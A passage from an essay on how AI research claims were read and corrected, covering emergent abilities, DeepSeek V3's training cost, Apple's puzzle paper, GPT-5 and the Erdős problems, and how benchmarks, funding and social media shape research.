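The paper's claims varied in strength. Its title was a question, and according to its abstract, emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property" of larger models. The limitations section included a warning that the paper did not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some reported ones seemed to be mirages. An early caption contained the stronger claim that researchers' choice of metrics creates emergent abilities.

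The preprint appeared on 28 April 2023. Ten days later, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published a news item about it, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). The item's title, unlike the paper's, had no question mark, and the item did not mention the paper's limitations. The institute linked the finding to an open letter in which more than 1,000 signatories had called for a pause in training large models, partly because of their "emergent capabilities". It then told readers that they need not worry about creating AGI by accident. Schaeffer himself told the institute that if AGI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

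That conclusion goes far beyond the experiments. The team took tasks on which others had already noticed a jump and found a measure that made the improvement look smooth. To predict a new ability, someone would have to know which ability to test for, find a measure of it that improves smoothly in small models, and work out what score the ability requires to be useful. The team did none of this for an ability that had not yet appeared.

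In December 2023 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave the work an outstanding paper award, as Schaeffer and colleagues note on their web page. The award recognized the full paper, including its limitations, but it also lent authority to the shorter version of its claim. In February 2024 Koyejo discussed the work on TWIML AI Podcast's *Are Emergent Behaviors in LLMs an Illusion?* (2024), and the podcast called the paper award-winning in its episode description. In March 2026 Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group asked on a slide in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026) whether emergence is real, and reduced the paper's answer to "no".

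Not every journalist simplified it. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, also from February 2024, said in its subheading that the abilities develop gradually "depending on how you measure them", and quoted several critics.

Jason Wei defended the earlier reports, arguing that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. His argument is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation, because a model can improve steadily at predicting digits and still become useful for addition quite suddenly. The same applies to a dangerous task with ten steps that must all succeed, where an all-or-nothing score would be the relevant one.

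Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that some jumps remain in the literature even when researchers use continuous measures or tasks with only one step. If he was right, scoring cannot explain every jump. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, added that the paper did not explain how to predict which measures would show a jump, or when, so the abilities were still unpredictable in practice.

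### Where the dispute stands

Neither reading dominates the research literature. *Emergence* (2025), a review across several sciences, reports that Wei and colleagues' paper has more than 5,500 citations and treats their account as "concrete and rigorous". *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) also presents sharp jumps as established, giving the example of arithmetic ability that appears suddenly at 13 billion parameters. Two years earlier, Schaeffer and colleagues had shown smooth improvement on this kind of task in the same family of models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the jumps but reports that their suddenness is in dispute.

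Surveys of emergent abilities can easily favour the first interpretation. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) drew on a Google Scholar search for papers containing the phrase "emergent abilities", which was less likely to find work by researchers who reject the idea and avoid the term. The survey asks whether the abilities really exist, but it also describes them as inherently hard to predict from the results of smaller models.

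Some newer evidence supports Tamkin's point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length, vocabulary and the difference between probability distributions. A harsh scoring rule cannot have caused these changes. However, the measures describe the text that small models produce, not how well the models perform a useful task, so the finding does not show that large models suddenly learn to add or reason.

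Researchers disagree partly because they use the word "emergent" differently. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some call an ability emergent merely because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Such an ability can still improve smoothly with size. The paper also mentions another explanation for the jumps, that larger models are predictably better at learning from examples in a prompt and, after further training, at following instructions. Small models might then fail because they do not understand what the test requires, and scores on many tasks would rise at once when models do understand.

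On present evidence, the scoring explanation is strong for arithmetic and other tasks that require a long exact answer. It is weaker for multiple-choice tests, and nobody has shown that it accounts for every reported jump. The claim that people will foresee important new abilities is weaker still, but there is a simple, direct way to test it. Before training a larger model, researchers could publish forecasts of its scores, including exact-match scores, on tasks where smaller models fail, then compare the forecasts with the results. Accurate forecasts across many tasks would support Schaeffer's reassurance, while large, unexplained misses would support Wei and colleagues' warning.

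## Four results from 2025 and 2026 and how they were read

For more than a decade, nobody could test Minsky and Papert's guess about larger neural networks. By 2025, people were interpreting AI results within hours, often on social media, and others were disputing those interpretations within days. Most of the posts and papers are dated, so readers can often tell who made a claim first, who repeated it and who checked it. The four episodes below are about the cost of training a Chinese model, an Apple paper on puzzles, an OpenAI claim about unsolved mathematics, and an Anthropic model that few outsiders could use.

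### DeepSeek's training cost

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. About a week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost 17% of its value in one day, according to *Anthropic CEO* (2025), an article on the Hugging Face website. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), published by RAND, linked the fall in technology shares to R1's low prices and to DeepSeek's report that it had trained a model as good as GPT-4 for $5.6 million. If strong models cost so little, AI companies might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed.

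The figure came from the month-old *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It described V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and not R1 itself.

| Stage of training V3 | Chip hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training on instructions and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
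| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is the cost of renting that many chip hours, not what DeepSeek spent on its own machines. The report states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The total also excludes the cost of developing the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

Outsiders could check whether the number of chip hours was plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token of text. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, because it sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, a design called a mixture of experts. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

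6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar estimate with its own formulas and got 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. It concluded that V3 still follows the earlier scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size, data and computing needs. This kind of estimate shows that DeepSeek could have trained V3 in the chip hours it reported, but it can't show that the company used no more than that.

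V3 was still cheap to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip hours to reach comparable or worse performance. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took, and would cost about $62 million at the same rent. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. V3's mixture-of-experts design, which other developers had known about for years, can therefore explain most of the difference. Investors who compared V3's $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending were comparing the rent for one training run with a company's whole budget.

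Corrections appeared almost at once. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that by 28 January analysts at Bank of America had called the cost claim "misleading" because it omitted research and experiments. The next day Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, published an essay arguing that V3 fit the existing trend of falling costs. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes his statement that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older at a good deal lower cost. Willison quoted his explanation that researchers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently. If the cost of a given level of performance falls fourfold each year, for example, a model nine months behind the leaders should cost about a third as much.

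Amodei had an interest in this reading because he sold competing models and had argued a few weeks earlier for stricter limits on chip exports to China. He gave the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "a few $10M's", which outsiders could not confirm. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a reader asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, an experimental version that the ARC Prize team considered much more important than R1. But the V3 report and the Llama figures supported his main point about cost, so it did not depend on trusting him.

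The same facts did not settle whether the export controls were working. On the day of Amodei's essay, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently. Amodei thought they were slowing it. DeepSeek's own chief executive had said that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. His statement supports the claim that the controls hurt, though a company short of chips can still learn useful things from the shortage.

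Researchers came to see $5.6 million as a believable price for one efficient training run but a poor guide to the cost of building an AI company. The information behind this reading had been public since December, but many more people started paying attention in late January, when R1 appeared at a low price. The fall in share prices is weak evidence of what investors believed about V3, since some may have sold only because they expected others to.

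### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

Five months later, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, seemed to report the opposite kind of surprise. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

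The models had to list every move. A program checked the list, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. For each puzzle size, the team collected 25 attempts per model and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did as well as or better than the reasoning versions. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard ones, the accuracy of both versions fell to zero, which the team called an accuracy collapse.

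Two further results seemed more damaging. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write out less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. They also did no better at Tower of Hanoi when the prompt included the procedure for solving it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack problem-solving skills that carry over to harder versions of a task.

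Part of the collapse may come from the scoring, as with emergent abilities. A tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the shortest solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.73% of the time, regardless of puzzle size, and its errors are independent.

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 6 | 63 | 84% |
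| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |

A model with a constant error rate per move would seem to collapse between seven and ten disks. It would also make its first mistake at about the same move with ten disks as with 12. Real models were less regular, and Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, yet got through more than 100 moves with ten.

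River Crossing fits the explanation even less well. The solution for three pairs of people takes 11 moves, and Claude typically went wrong by the fourth. The puzzle is also small. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula by which three pairs and a boat have at most 128 possible arrangements, while eight disks on three pegs have 6,561. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training because the web contains few examples. If so, familiarity mattered more than difficulty, which is a real weakness.

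Much of the reaction didn't depend on the paper's data. Many readers took the title as the finding. One widely shared post, reported by VentureBeat, said Apple had "just proved" that these models do not reason at all. Gary Marcus asked in a headline whether the paper was a knockout blow for language models. Other people noticed that the paper had appeared just before Apple's annual developer conference and suspected that a company behind in AI wanted to lower expectations.

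### The objections, and a joke that readers believed

The most popular objection was that the models had run out of space to write their answers. A critic who posts as @scaling01 argued that no model could solve towers of more than 13 disks because none could write out so many moves. At ten tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the 64,000 limit. The objection therefore holds for the largest towers, but it cannot explain failures at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes about 2,600 tokens.

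Some critics thought the models had chosen to stop early, and @scaling01 had found outputs in which a model said it was cutting the list of moves short. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of the paper that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle came at around move 40 of 255. A list cut short to save space would be correct up to the point where it stopped, but these lists contained errors.

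Critics also correctly objected that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat seats three. The team had tested such puzzles and counted the failures against the models. In the revised paper, they dropped these puzzles, along with towers of more than 12 disks. They described the change gently, as a response to a shift in the puzzle's "dynamics", and argued that their conclusion survives because most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs.

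Lawrence Chan of METR asked why anyone should judge a model without the tools it normally has, The Decoder reported. A model that cannot list the 32,767 moves for 15 disks can write a short program that does so instantly. Shojaee and colleagues answered that they had excluded tools deliberately, as a teacher might make students do integration by hand. Both positions are reasonable, because Chan's concerns what a system can get done and theirs concerns what the model can do unaided. The dispute over "reasoning" was partly about which of these the word should mean.

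The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was a joke. Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, had Anthropic's Claude Opus write most of the short paper and posted it with the model as first author. The paper combined the objections about output limits and impossible puzzles with a new test, in which Lawsen asked several models for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy but admitted in a footnote that he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

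The first version also contained a calculation that seemed to explain the collapse exactly. It assumed that a model must write out the whole list of moves again at every step, so a limit of 64,000 tokens would run out at six or seven disks, just before the models began to fail. Readers pointed out that the models do not work this way. With the corrected assumption, the limit is reached at 12 or 13 disks, which no longer matches the collapse. The revised version acknowledges the error but keeps its main conclusion, and now attributes the early failures to the models stopping on their own.

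By then news outlets were covering the joke. On 13 June, 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) called it a detailed rebuttal. AI Central's *The Anthropic Rebuttal* and RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* both wrongly presented it as a reply from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, though RCR Wireless later added a correction. VentureBeat said that its staff were not machine-learning researchers and could not say whether Apple was wrong, then reported that Lawsen's test had eliminated the collapse entirely.

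Within days, Lawsen explained that he had meant the refutation as obvious satire. A researcher had told him that reviewers regularly see conference submissions of about this quality, so it looked like an ordinary paper. Kellogg (2025) quoted this explanation in *Bluesky Thread* on 16 June. On the same day, Fudzilla (2025) was still crediting the refutation to "a top boffin".

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus complained that people were still circulating the joke as if it were convincing. He was right about its errors, and about readers who wanted any reply at all. But the joke was correct that River Crossing with six pairs and three seats is impossible, and Apple's team removed those puzzles. Marcus also suggested that his own defence of the paper must be strong because about 90,000 people had read it and nobody had written a convincing reply. That is poor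 evidence, since most readers will never check an argument, whether or not they like it.

Willison (2025) was unusually open about how he formed his opinion of Apple's paper. He had skimmed it, seen enough good rebuttals to decide it was not worth more of his time, and thought it had received far more attention than it deserved. This was sensible for someone who cares mainly about whether the models are useful, but because he was relying on the rebuttals, his post added no separate evidence against the paper.

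### What the reruns found

Apple had published its prompts, so anyone with a chatbot subscription could try the puzzles. The blogger 0x4d44 tried one with 15 disks in *One bad apple*. In July, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council published a more systematic check, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Apple had not tested, and ran each version of a puzzle ten times.

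To test whether output length was to blame, the researchers asked the model for only a few moves of Tower of Hanoi at a time and gave it the current position before each request. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so length was not the whole problem. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, struggling with as few as four disks and often repeating loops of legal moves.

River Crossing gave the opposite result. When the test included only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. It also had little trouble with a two-seat boat, where the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. The hardest puzzles were those with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, which have very few solutions.

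The results weakened both popular readings. The Tower of Hanoi result counts against the claim that the collapse was only an artefact of the test. The River Crossing result counts against a general limit on reasoning, since a different model from the same period solved puzzles that the models Apple tested could not. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that the models search through possible moves in ways that nobody yet understands well. Their study used one model and ten runs per puzzle, so it is better evidence against the two popular readings than for any other explanation.

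### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems when he died in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 OpenAI staff used GPT-5 to search for existing work on these problems. Within a few days, an accurate report about that search became a false claim about new mathematics. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) reconstructs how this happened.

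- On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 was superhuman at searching the literature. It had "solved" problem 339, in quotation marks, by discovering that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier.
- Mark Sellke, another mathematician, then reported that GPT-5 had done this for ten problems "listed as open" and had made significant partial progress on 11 more.
- Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all of them open for decades.

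Each statement differed only slightly from the one before. Sellke's version left out that the solutions already existed, though "listed as open" was still true. Weil's version described the problems as unsolved, when they were only listed as open on a website. The verb "found" made this shift easier because it can mean either locating an existing solution or working out a new one. The Decoder thought the ambiguity was hard to excuse in Bubeck's case, since he had also used the phrase "found solutions" and knew what the model had contributed.

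Bloom replied that this was a "dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he does not know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis called the episode embarrassing. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that OpenAI's staff deleted the post and apologised. All this happened by 20 October, eight days after Bubeck's first post.

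Almost everyone who accepted the correction did so on Bloom's word. They had very good reason to trust him, because he had written the label that Weil misread and knew better than anyone what it meant. Doubters could also look up the old papers. A single post ended the belief that GPT-5 had solved the problems, as one would expect of a fragile cascade.

Bloom had also called the model's literature search useful and impressive. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought AI's near-term value lay more in such time-consuming work than in the hardest open problems. Many people concluded more broadly that AI systems could only retrieve mathematics people had already done. The episode seemed a perfect example of the remark Marcus had quoted with approval in June, that language models are "decent solvers of already solved problems".

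### The problems that AI systems did solve

The broader reading lasted only a few months. According to *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), a system combining OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, a program from the company Harmonic, produced a proof early in 2026 that resolved Erdős problem 728. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The mathematician Sothanaphan then rewrote it in a form people could read.

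Google's researchers used a Gemini-based system to search systematically through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open, and human experts judged the promising answers. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), they counted 13 problems as addressed. The system had produced apparently new solutions to five and found solutions to the other eight in the literature. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) divides the 13 into four new solutions and nine old ones.

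On either count, most of the successes were solutions already in the literature, like those that had embarrassed OpenAI, and four or five were new solutions, as Weil had claimed. The new solutions came from fewer than 1% of the problems searched. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* adds that the problems may not have been very hard. An Erdős problem can stay open for decades because nobody has seriously tried to solve it, so its age is weak evidence of its difficulty.

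Larger results followed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that a model had disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry, and that on 1 August the company posted about ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers called one of OpenAI's results that year a milestone, but cautions that no peer-reviewed journal had yet published the AI solutions to open Erdős problems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) counts some of the year's solutions as fully autonomous and others as joint work by people and AI.

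A Lean proof removes most doubt about whether an argument is correct, provided that the formal statement matches the original problem. It cannot show that the result is new, and Weil's claim was wrong only about novelty. Anyone claiming a new proof still needs either someone who knows the literature or a good literature search, which is the ability that OpenAI oversold in 2025.

The word "open" has also remained ambiguous. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveys papers that report AI work on open problems and finds dates of origin for 329 of the problems. Of these, 92 were posed before 2000 and 36 in 2026. A headline about AI solving open problems could refer to a question that had gone unsolved for decades or to one posed a few months earlier.

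Bloom's correction still holds because his claim about ten problems was narrow and true. The people who went wrong later had treated it as evidence about what AI systems would be able to do. The evidence in October 2025 showed only that one model had not solved those ten problems, which did not rule out another model solving one of them by January.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders could examine the evidence in the first three episodes. In April 2026, however, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, so most commentators could not test the model and had to rely on the company's account. By Goldman's rule, articles that only repeated that account added no evidence for it.

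The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR were better placed to judge because both ran their own tests of the model, which could have contradicted Anthropic. METR attached caveats to its estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for software tasks, which exceeded the public's forecast in the LEAP survey.

Marcus argued that Mythos was close to the existing trend. People without access to the model could make and check this argument because it needs only published scores. It is also compatible with a large improvement. Mythos slightly more than doubled the previous best of about 1.5 hours. That is a little over seven months of progress if task length doubles every seven months, the pace LEAP's median expert had implied, and about four months if it doubles every four. Whether Mythos was ahead of the trend therefore depends on which rate a person accepts and how much earlier the previous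 leader had appeared.

The model could be on trend and still be harmful or important. A steady trend eventually reaches abilities that matter, and may do so without an unusual jump. A single figure for software tasks cannot show whether Anthropic's wider claims are true, and people without access to the model had few other ways to test them.

### What cheap checking changed

| Episode | What an outsider could check | When a correction or outside test appeared | What held up |
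|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The exclusions in the V3 report, and rough arithmetic | Within two days of the fall in Nvidia's shares | A low but believable cost for one training run |
| Apple | The puzzles, using published prompts | Objections within days, a replication in July | Real failures, mixed with faults in the test |
| Erdős | The old papers, and what "open" meant | Within eight days of the first post | A successful literature search |
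| Mythos | Published scores, but not the model | METR's figure in May | No agreed reading |

People corrected these mistakes quickly because the claims were easy to check, but they did not check first. Anyone could have read the exclusions in DeepSeek's report during the month before the crash. By the time reports took Lawsen's joke seriously, his critics could already have noticed that eight disks need fewer than 3,000 tokens. As with the mismatched scores for GPT-6 Astra, the information that would have prevented each mistake was available from the start, but people had no reason to look for it.

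The type of claim also mattered. Bloom could settle the argument about ten problems because it depended on a plain fact, but rerunning an experiment could not settle whether models reason, because people who accepted the same results still disagreed about what counts as reasoning. If a model failed to list the moves for 15 disks but then wrote a program that listed them, Marcus and Chan would each feel that the result confirmed their own view.

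Corrections also became exaggerated as they spread. "These ten solutions already existed" became "AI can only find existing solutions", and "some of the puzzles were impossible" became "the collapse was an illusion". People who had just caught an exaggeration seem to have been less careful in their replies. In each case, experts were willing to check the first claim, but fewer usually checked the exaggerated correction, so it took later events or experiments to correct it.

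### Why four famous cases cannot give a rate

An episode becomes famous partly because the first popular reading of the result was wrong, so these episodes can't show that such readings are usually wrong. Suppose AI companies and researchers publish 1,000 surprising results, and the first popular reading is mistaken for 50 of them. If a mistaken reading has a 20% chance of causing a famous controversy and a correct one has a 1% chance, about ten mistaken readings and about ten correct ones will become famous. Someone who studied only the famous cases would estimate the error rate at about 50%, when it is 5%.

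The bias can also run in the other direction, because a mistaken reading that nobody checks does not become a famous mistake, and people go on believing it. Errors that are easy to expose are more likely to be recorded, which makes correction look faster than it is on average. Correction took eight days in a case where the website's owner was reading the posts, but nobody can say how long it takes when the only people able to check a claim work for the company that made it.

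A fair estimate would start from a list fixed in advance, such as every capability claim in five companies' launch posts over one year. Two people who did not know how the claims had turned out would record how most coverage interpreted each one in its first week. A year later, other people would judge which interpretations had held up and separately count those that nobody had tested.

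## How a dominant reading steers research

After a neural network won the ImageNet contest in 2012, a researcher could conclude that neural networks were good at labelling photographs, or that most AI researchers should now work on them. The second conclusion had larger effects because it led people to move money, jobs and computers towards neural networks, and work on other methods stopped growing. Publication records document this shift well, but they are much worse evidence of whether researchers switched because neural networks were better or because everyone else was switching.

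### From a shared reading to an agenda

A dominant reading steers research most directly through funding. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) describe how ARPA (now DARPA) gave two or three million dollars a year, with few conditions, to leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Edward Feigenbaum, a member of this group, recalled meetings at which 20 or 30 grant-holders helped the agency plan its next year or two of projects, so the agency was taking advice on what to support from people whose approach it already favoured.

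Hiring steers research more slowly. Google recruited Hinton and Facebook recruited LeCun for their new laboratories. Students who chose thesis topics with such jobs in mind later reviewed papers and hired others.

Peer reviewers can enforce a reading without discussing it. Koch and Peterson report that a record benchmark score gradually became almost essential for acceptance at the main machine learning conferences. Researchers can also set up new venues for an approach. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference dedicated to deep learning in 2013, the year after the ImageNet result. Researchers may also avoid a topic because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that reviewers dislike it. Language researchers may have done this in 2022, when they greatly overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling.

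Benchmarks determine which strengths count. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose method A gets 90% of answers right after 1,000 examples and 92% after a million, while method B gets 60% and then 95%. The plot shows that A is better when data are scarce. A table of final scores, which most papers now print, shows only that B is more accurate after a million examples.

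Access to computing power limits who can pursue an idea. Koch and Peterson report that Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation was "the path of least resistance" because it guaranteed some improvement, while nobody could schedule an intellectual breakthrough. Once most groups take that path, few people are left to produce evidence about the alternatives, which is the danger in Zollman's model.

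### How benchmarks helped deep learning to win

Benchmarks first gained influence by overturning a dominant reading. In the mid-1980s DARPA had little money for speech recognition and wanted to know what its spending achieved. A programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest in which programs would transcribe recordings their builders had never heard. The most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also credits DARPA's authority and money with making such contests the norm in AI.

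The first contest, in 1987, was between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon and a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The contest scored programs by the number of words they got right, so experts' reputations could not affect the result. The hidden Markov model won narrowly that year and clearly the next, when five more teams competed.

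Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for terms associated with five approaches and estimated how quickly researchers were publishing on each. Until about 2012, several approaches were popular at different times. In 2013, the publication rate for deep learning began to rise rapidly, while the rates for the others stayed flat.

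Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture" and write that the other approaches "effectively faded away". The flat lines support the weaker claim that these approaches lost share while their output held steady. If a method keeps producing 200 papers a year while the field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000, its share falls from 20% to 2%, but as many people as before may still understand it and be able to revive it.

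Some researchers blame benchmarks for part of the shift. When a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to improve the current best model slightly. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that deep networks made the field more dependent on benchmarks. Nobody can easily explain how such a network reaches its answers, so reviewers have little else to judge it by.

Some of the scores that steer this process are close to noise. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should value ideas above small leaderboard gains, describes a "benchmark lottery" in which the choice of test set often decides which model wins. Random variation between training runs can also exceed the reported gain. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of half a point. If each is run once, one will appear to lead by more than half a point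 almost half the time.

ImageNet's winning margin was real, however, so it gave researchers a good reason to switch as well as a fashion to follow, and historians cannot separate the two. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning won because it could exploit large datasets and graphics chips, without any major intellectual advance. The 2012 network closely resembled one that LeCun had built in 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable connections instead of about 10,000. Still, the ability to improve with more data and computing power is a real advantage.

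The shift has since reached other sciences. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that the number of deep learning papers has grown faster than total scientific output since 2015 in all four broad domains it examines. The number of papers using linear or logistic regression has stagnated or grown more slowly than output in their fields. Scientists mostly use regression to estimate how one thing affects another, such as how smoking affects the risk of cancer, and mostly use deep networks to predict. They may have adopted deep learning because it works better, because it is fashionable, or because they now ask different questions, and the paper counts can't distinguish between these reasons.

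### Has AI research become narrower?

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tried to measure how varied AI research is as a whole, which counting papers on one method cannot show. They downloaded 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review, and picked out those about AI. They then used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same abstracts, and found 750 topics. They dropped 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret and measured the diversity of the rest in three ways.

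To see how the measures differ, suppose a field has three topics. Image recognition and speech recognition are similar, at a distance of 0.2, and symbolic logic is far from both, at 0.8.

| Share of papers on images, speech and logic | Concentration | Rao–Stirling diversity | Weitzman diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.42 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 1.0 |

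Concentration is the sum of the squared shares, so a higher number means less balance. It gives the last two fields the same score, although the second has lost most of its work on logic and the third has lost only one of two similar topics. The Rao–Stirling measure distinguishes them because it is the average distance between the topics of two papers drawn at random. The Weitzman measure adds up the branches of a family tree of topics regardless of how many papers each topic has, so it would stay at 1.0 even if only one person still worked on logic.

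On the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and then mostly levelled off. The team found a similar pattern when they used a different topic model and when they sampled the same number of papers from each year. The early deep learning boom therefore made AI research more varied, as people tried the new methods on many problems. "Narrowing" is a strong word for the plateau that followed. The data also end in August 2020, before most of the growth in large language models.

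Klinger and colleagues also found that, in random samples of 1,000 papers, those with a company author were less diverse than those from other institutions on every version of every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and computing hardware, and did less work on health or on AI's legal and ethical implications.

A second analysis, of 188 organisations, is less convincing. It adjusted for how many papers each organisation had published, and the difference between companies and others was more than twice its standard error in only two of nine versions. The published asterisks mark many more results as significant than the accompanying figures support. Some of the narrowest organisations were elite universities such as MIT and Stanford, though these estimates had wide margins of error.

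Papers involving companies received an average of 26.5 citations, and other papers received 13.6. Klinger and colleagues' model, which adjusts for year, topic and the number of institutions involved, implies that company papers received about 2.1 times as many citations as the rest. Companies might be cited more because they do more useful work or release more code for others to build on. Their names might also attract readers, as they improved reviewers' opinions in the conference experiment by Tomkins and colleagues. Klinger and colleagues describe their study as descriptive, not causal. They also concede that some diversity may be unhelpful, if it comes from researchers who keep to old methods out of habit or because they cannot afford new ones.

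### Two accounts that many researchers follow

AI researchers post far more papers than anyone can read, so many rely on social media to decide what to read. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two accounts on X (formerly Twitter), run by Aran Komatsuzaki and a user called AK, that regularly share new AI papers with a large audience.

The team matched each paper the accounts had shared with one they had not. Both papers in a pair had appeared at the same venue in the same year, had similarly prominent authors and were on nearly the same topic. The 6,890 papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. The 955 papers Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, compared with 12 for their matches.

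To check whether the two men choose better papers, Weissburg and colleagues compared peer reviewers' scores. They found no significant difference between shared papers and their matches, though only 939 of 7,222 pairs had scores. The men posted half of the shared papers within 24 hours of release, so they were not reacting to citations.

Sharing was associated with a 19-point increase in the chance that a paper would be in the more-cited half, and a nine-point increase in its chance of reaching the top tenth. These figures do not allow for differences that the matching missed. To correct for those, the team used review scores as a stand-in for unmeasured quality:

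estimated effect = difference in the share of highly cited papers − difference in the share of highly scored papers

For example, if shared papers were 19 points more likely to be highly cited and four points more likely to have high review scores, the estimate would be the difference, 15 points. The corrected effects were smaller than the original ones, but all remained above zero.

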